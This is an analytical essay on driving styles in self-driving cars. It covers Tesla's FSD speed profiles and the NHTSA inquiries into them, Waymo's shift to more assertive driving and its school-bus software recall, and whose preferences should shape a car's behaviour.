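A car in danger needs some manoeuvre that avoids the crash, and limits meant to make the ride pleasant can remove it. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, trained planners in simulation with different hard limits on acceleration and jerk. They tested each planner on 10,000 scenarios, and report averages over three training runs:

| Limits | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
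|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Extremes of human driving | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Comfortable for seated passengers | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The first row overstates the benefit of unlimited control, because those cars often avoided collisions by making sudden movements that no passenger would accept. The other two rows are a fairer comparison. Keeping the ride comfortable raised collisions by 38%, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that the tighter limits restrict a car's defensive maneuvers.

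They prefer hard limits to penalties, because a planner with a penalty still makes an uncomfortable move whenever the benefit is large enough. But most passengers would want it to make that move, since a car should brake as hard as it can if the alternative is hitting a cyclist. A rulebook can allow this by ranking comfort below collision avoidance, so that the planner can exceed the comfort limit in an emergency.

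Preference tuning can also remove manoeuvres, even when no one sets a limit. Suppose the cyclist falls and only hard braking avoids a collision. If the planner gives hard braking a 5% probability in that scene, a set of 100 candidates has a 99.4% chance of including it. If tuning for an aggressive style cuts the probability to 0.5%, that chance falls to 39%, and even a perfect filter can't choose hard braking when the set doesn't include it.

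Tuning made TrajHF's candidate trajectories less varied, but it isn't known whether the lost ones included escape manoeuvres. A carmaker could find out by replaying recorded emergencies with the planner before and after tuning, and counting how often at least one candidate avoids the crash. A separate emergency planner that keeps hard braking and swerving available in every driving style would reduce the danger, though it would still have to detect the emergency in time.

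## Driving styles on public roads and whose preference counts

Companies already operate or sell cars with different driving styles on public roads. Tesla lets owners choose how assertively their cars drive, and Waymo has made its robotaxis more assertive. Neither company has disclosed how it trained these styles, so their experience is evidence about style and safety but not about preference training.

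### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Drivers could once set its top speed. In version 14, released in 2025, Tesla replaced that setting with five "speed profiles", from Sloth to Mad Max, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). The profile also affects how often the car overtakes and changes lanes.

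Tesla released its Mad Max driving profile in mid-October 2025. In the release note, reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, the next most assertive profile, but gave no figures for either.

Many owners want to choose the speed themselves and have the profile control only the style. Because each profile sets both, a driver can't ask for a high speed with few lane changes. IT之家 also describes profiles that changed noticeably between software updates. Some owners found Standard too fast, while others saw Mad Max drive below the speed limit.

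In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the company had no plans to bring back the top-speed setting. He called it an "anti-pattern", a programmers' term for a popular solution that causes more problems than it solves. He repeated that Tesla is working to fit FSD to each driver's preferences, but did not say how. Tesla could train FSD with a reward learned from takeovers, or engineers could just set a few numbers by hand.

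The Chinese version of Tesla's FSD may give drivers more control. *特斯拉辅助驾驶FSD推送，五种驾驶风格随心切换*, by the car blogger 王工拆车 (December 2026), describes five driving styles and a scroll wheel for adjusting the top speed.

### What the US regulator asked Tesla

Within days of the release of Tesla's Mad Max driver assistance mode, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked Tesla for more information about it. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws. Tesla had just reposted a social media post that described Mad Max as weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace".

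NHTSA was already investigating FSD for breaking traffic laws. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (October 7, 2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common complaints were that cars ran red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla ran a red light.

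Mad Max can't have caused the incidents in those 58 reports, because NHTSA had the reports about a week before Tesla released the profile. The agency sent Tesla detailed questions on December 3 in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports. The questions cover red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings, but don't mention Mad Max, the other profiles or speeding.

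For each incident, NHTSA asked for the software version and any alerts to the driver, but not the selected profile. The vehicle logs it also requested might show the profile. To compare violation rates, the agency would also need to know how far people drive in each profile, but it asked for total miles with FSD switched on, without a breakdown by profile. If Mad Max accounted for 10% of violations, its violations per mile would be twice the average with 5% of the miles and half the average with 20%.

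In January 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla extra time for some of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). In March, Electrek reported that the investigation was still running alongside two other federal inquiries into FSD. NHTSA has published no finding on whether Mad Max is safe.

The agency is also deciding whether to grant a petition about Tesla's own robotaxis, which allegedly exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), opened on October 9, covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes.

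Tesla's own safety figures are a poor substitute for a regulator's findings. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office cited a Reuters investigation and argued that Tesla appears to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo decides how boldly its robotaxis drive. They used to drive extremely politely, waiting if they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that by autumn 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed the cars driving less politely.

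Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without making them more assertive. According to Bindley's interview in Connecticut Public's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Waymo says it didn't intend the cars to bend traffic rules.

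Some of the behavior people saw went beyond assertiveness. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Bindley also describes a car that changed lanes without signalling. Skipping the signal saves no time, so it looks more like a fault than a bolder driving style.

Waymo reported 100 million driverless miles and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. According to NHTSA, Waymo reached 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. If Waymo's comparison is based on those first 100 million miles, it probably describes mostly the older, more cautious driving. Crash rates from before and after the change to more assertive driving would be much better evidence about its safety.

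Ludwick described the aim of the change but not the training method. Waymo researchers have published work on preference tuning, including VL-DPO, but that doesn't mean the robotaxis use it. Giving progress more weight when the software selects a plan could also make a car more assertive without retraining.

### A car that tried not to block a school bus

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymos sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

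1. The software already had features to stop a Waymo from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as buses.
2. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.
3. While waiting for a school bus, the software now sometimes calculated that the Waymo was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The Waymo then drove on to get out of the way, past the flashing lights.

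Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and changed it so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In rulebook terms, the software had ranked two rules in the wrong order, and the mistake had no known effect until engineers changed a different part of the system. A carmaker that tests a driving style once and then updates its prediction software could miss a similar problem.

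The recall report doesn't link the fault to Waymo's push for assertiveness. But Ludwick's reason for that push was that passive cars get in the way, and the features that caused the fault were meant to address a similar problem.

On November 17, Waymo finished installing a software fix meant to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, and it said the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children arrive and leave, and Waymo declined. The district had by then documented 19 violations, and NHTSA official Topka asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would comply with the request.

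At least one later incident had nothing to do with driving style. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, records that five other vehicles passed the bus.

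On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix in every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

NHTSA has also been investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica (NHTSA, 2026, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*). In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Two more recalls followed in November and covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled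 by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A car that drives into a closed lane has probably failed to recognise the closure. Moving off in front of a police officer could also be a recognition failure, or the planner could be putting too much weight on making progress.

### The passenger's claim

Elluswamy aims to fit the car to its driver, which is the simplest answer to whose preference should count. Tesla owners who want more control over speed point out that a wrong speed is a common reason for taking over, and some often switch FSD off because of it. If the system drives more safely than the owner, a style the owner dislikes could make the trip more dangerous by leading them to switch it off.

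Passengers can also benefit from assertive driving. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, told Bindley that she used to avoid them for trips downtown because they weren't agile enough. She now takes them there and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, although she finds they sometimes pass other cars very closely.

Basu and colleagues found that people tend to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own, so letting passengers decide wouldn't necessarily fill the roads with aggressive cars. But a passenger who does choose an aggressive style also exposes other people to its risks.

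### Other road users' claim

A self-driving car's driving style can affect people who chose neither the ride nor its risks. Marc Schreiber was walking through a crosswalk and had just cleared the front of a Waymo when it started to accelerate. He told Bindley that he was "taken off guard" and had liked Waymos better when they followed traffic laws strictly. Austin's school district had a more serious objection. Its lawyer described a Waymo that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road", according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

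However, other road users don't all want the same thing. Cossette Drossler, who also lives in San Francisco, doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops completely on a quiet street with nobody around. But Drossler doesn't fully trust the cars to judge when a rolling stop is safe.

Current preference training leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. The judgements come from drivers, passengers, people who watch recordings, or a model that stands in for them. A pedestrian can't take over the car, so if it frightens someone at a crosswalk but the passenger doesn't mind, the takeover data won't include the incident. Researchers could collect the missing judgements by having people experience the car's driving in a simulator as pedestrians or cyclists, then choose which of two passes they prefer.

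### The claim of public rules

NHTSA says Tesla drivers must obey every traffic law, and it made no exception for Mad Max mode. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want carmakers to agree with regulators, rather than with each passenger, on the numbers used to calculate a safe following distance. One argument for public rules is that people need to predict what a car will do. Schreiber, for example, could cross more confidently if every car waited until he was out of the way, whoever was inside.

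Ludwick objects that the rules can conflict. A driver isn't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but also shouldn't obstruct traffic. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, Waymos now cross the line to get around it, as a human driver would. The exception is reasonable, but the company chose it, and the school bus recall shows that choosing between two rules can go badly. Regulators could ask companies to publish such exceptions before the cars use them.

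Traffic laws also permit a wide range of driving, some of it unpleasant for people nearby. Even if everyone agrees that the law comes first, they still have to decide whose preference counts when choosing among legal driving styles.

### A request to speed with the traffic

Suppose the limit is 100 km/h, most cars are doing 115, and the passenger asks the car to keep up. Tesla's Mad Max mode may already do this, since Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* mentions reports that it exceeds speed limits. Keeping up saves the passenger about a minute and a half over 20 kilometres, and the drivers behind may be grateful not to have to overtake.

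Part of the risk of driving faster falls on whoever is ahead. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² might just manage to stop from 100 km/h before reaching a broken-down vehicle. From 115 km/h, with the same distance to stop, it would hit that vehicle at about 60 km/h.

The "flow of traffic" also depends on what automated cars do. If a third of the cars on a road copied the speed of the others, speeding drivers would set the pace for all of them, and anyone keeping to the limit would feel more pressure to hurry. If 100 km/h is too slow for the road, raising the limit is the better remedy, because other road users then have a say. Until then, the car should refuse the request and keep to the slow lane, where other drivers can pass it easily.

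### A close but legal pass

Suppose the law requires at least a metre of clearance when passing a cyclist. With an oncoming car approaching, a self-driving car can pass now with 1.1 metres of clearance or wait 6 seconds and pass with 2 metres. Both passes are legal, so the law doesn't determine which one the car should choose. The passenger might prefer to go now, while the cyclist would almost certainly prefer the car to wait.

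If the planner adds up everyone's preferences, the cyclist can be put in danger just because more people are in a hurry. Suppose each second of delay counts as one point of harm per vehicle, and the close pass counts as 10 points of harm to the cyclist. With nobody behind the car, a six-second wait adds up to 6 points, so the car waits. With one vehicle behind, the same wait adds up to 12 points, so the car squeezes past, even though the danger to the cyclist is the same.

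It would be fairer to set a minimum clearance from cyclists that no driving style can reduce, because saving a passenger six seconds is a weak reason to frighten someone who has no protection in a crash. Cyclists should be asked what the minimum should be, but they shouldn't set it alone. They may want more than the law requires, especially when cars pass fast, and too large a clearance would leave cars stuck behind them on narrow roads. The passenger's preference could still affect how promptly the car pulls out and how hard it accelerates.

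### Who answers for a violation

NHTSA says the driver is responsible for traffic violations in a Tesla using FSD (Supervised), even if the driver selected the Mad Max profile. IT之家 notes that owners also have to pay any speeding tickets. Yet Tesla decides how fast each profile drives and can change it in an update. A driver who chose Standard because it kept to the limit could get a ticket if an update made it faster, even without changing any settings.

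Tesla can still be responsible for a defect despite the driver's legal duty. NHTSA is examining whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to intervene. The agency's statements about drivers also don't determine who has to pay damages after a crash.

When police in San Bruno stopped the Waymo that had made the illegal U-turn, they couldn't issue a citation because California law didn't yet allow one for a car without a driver. Since July 2026, the state's Assembly Bill 1777 has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. If a robotaxi company in California let passengers choose a driving style that broke the speed limit, the notice would therefore go to the company rather than the passenger.
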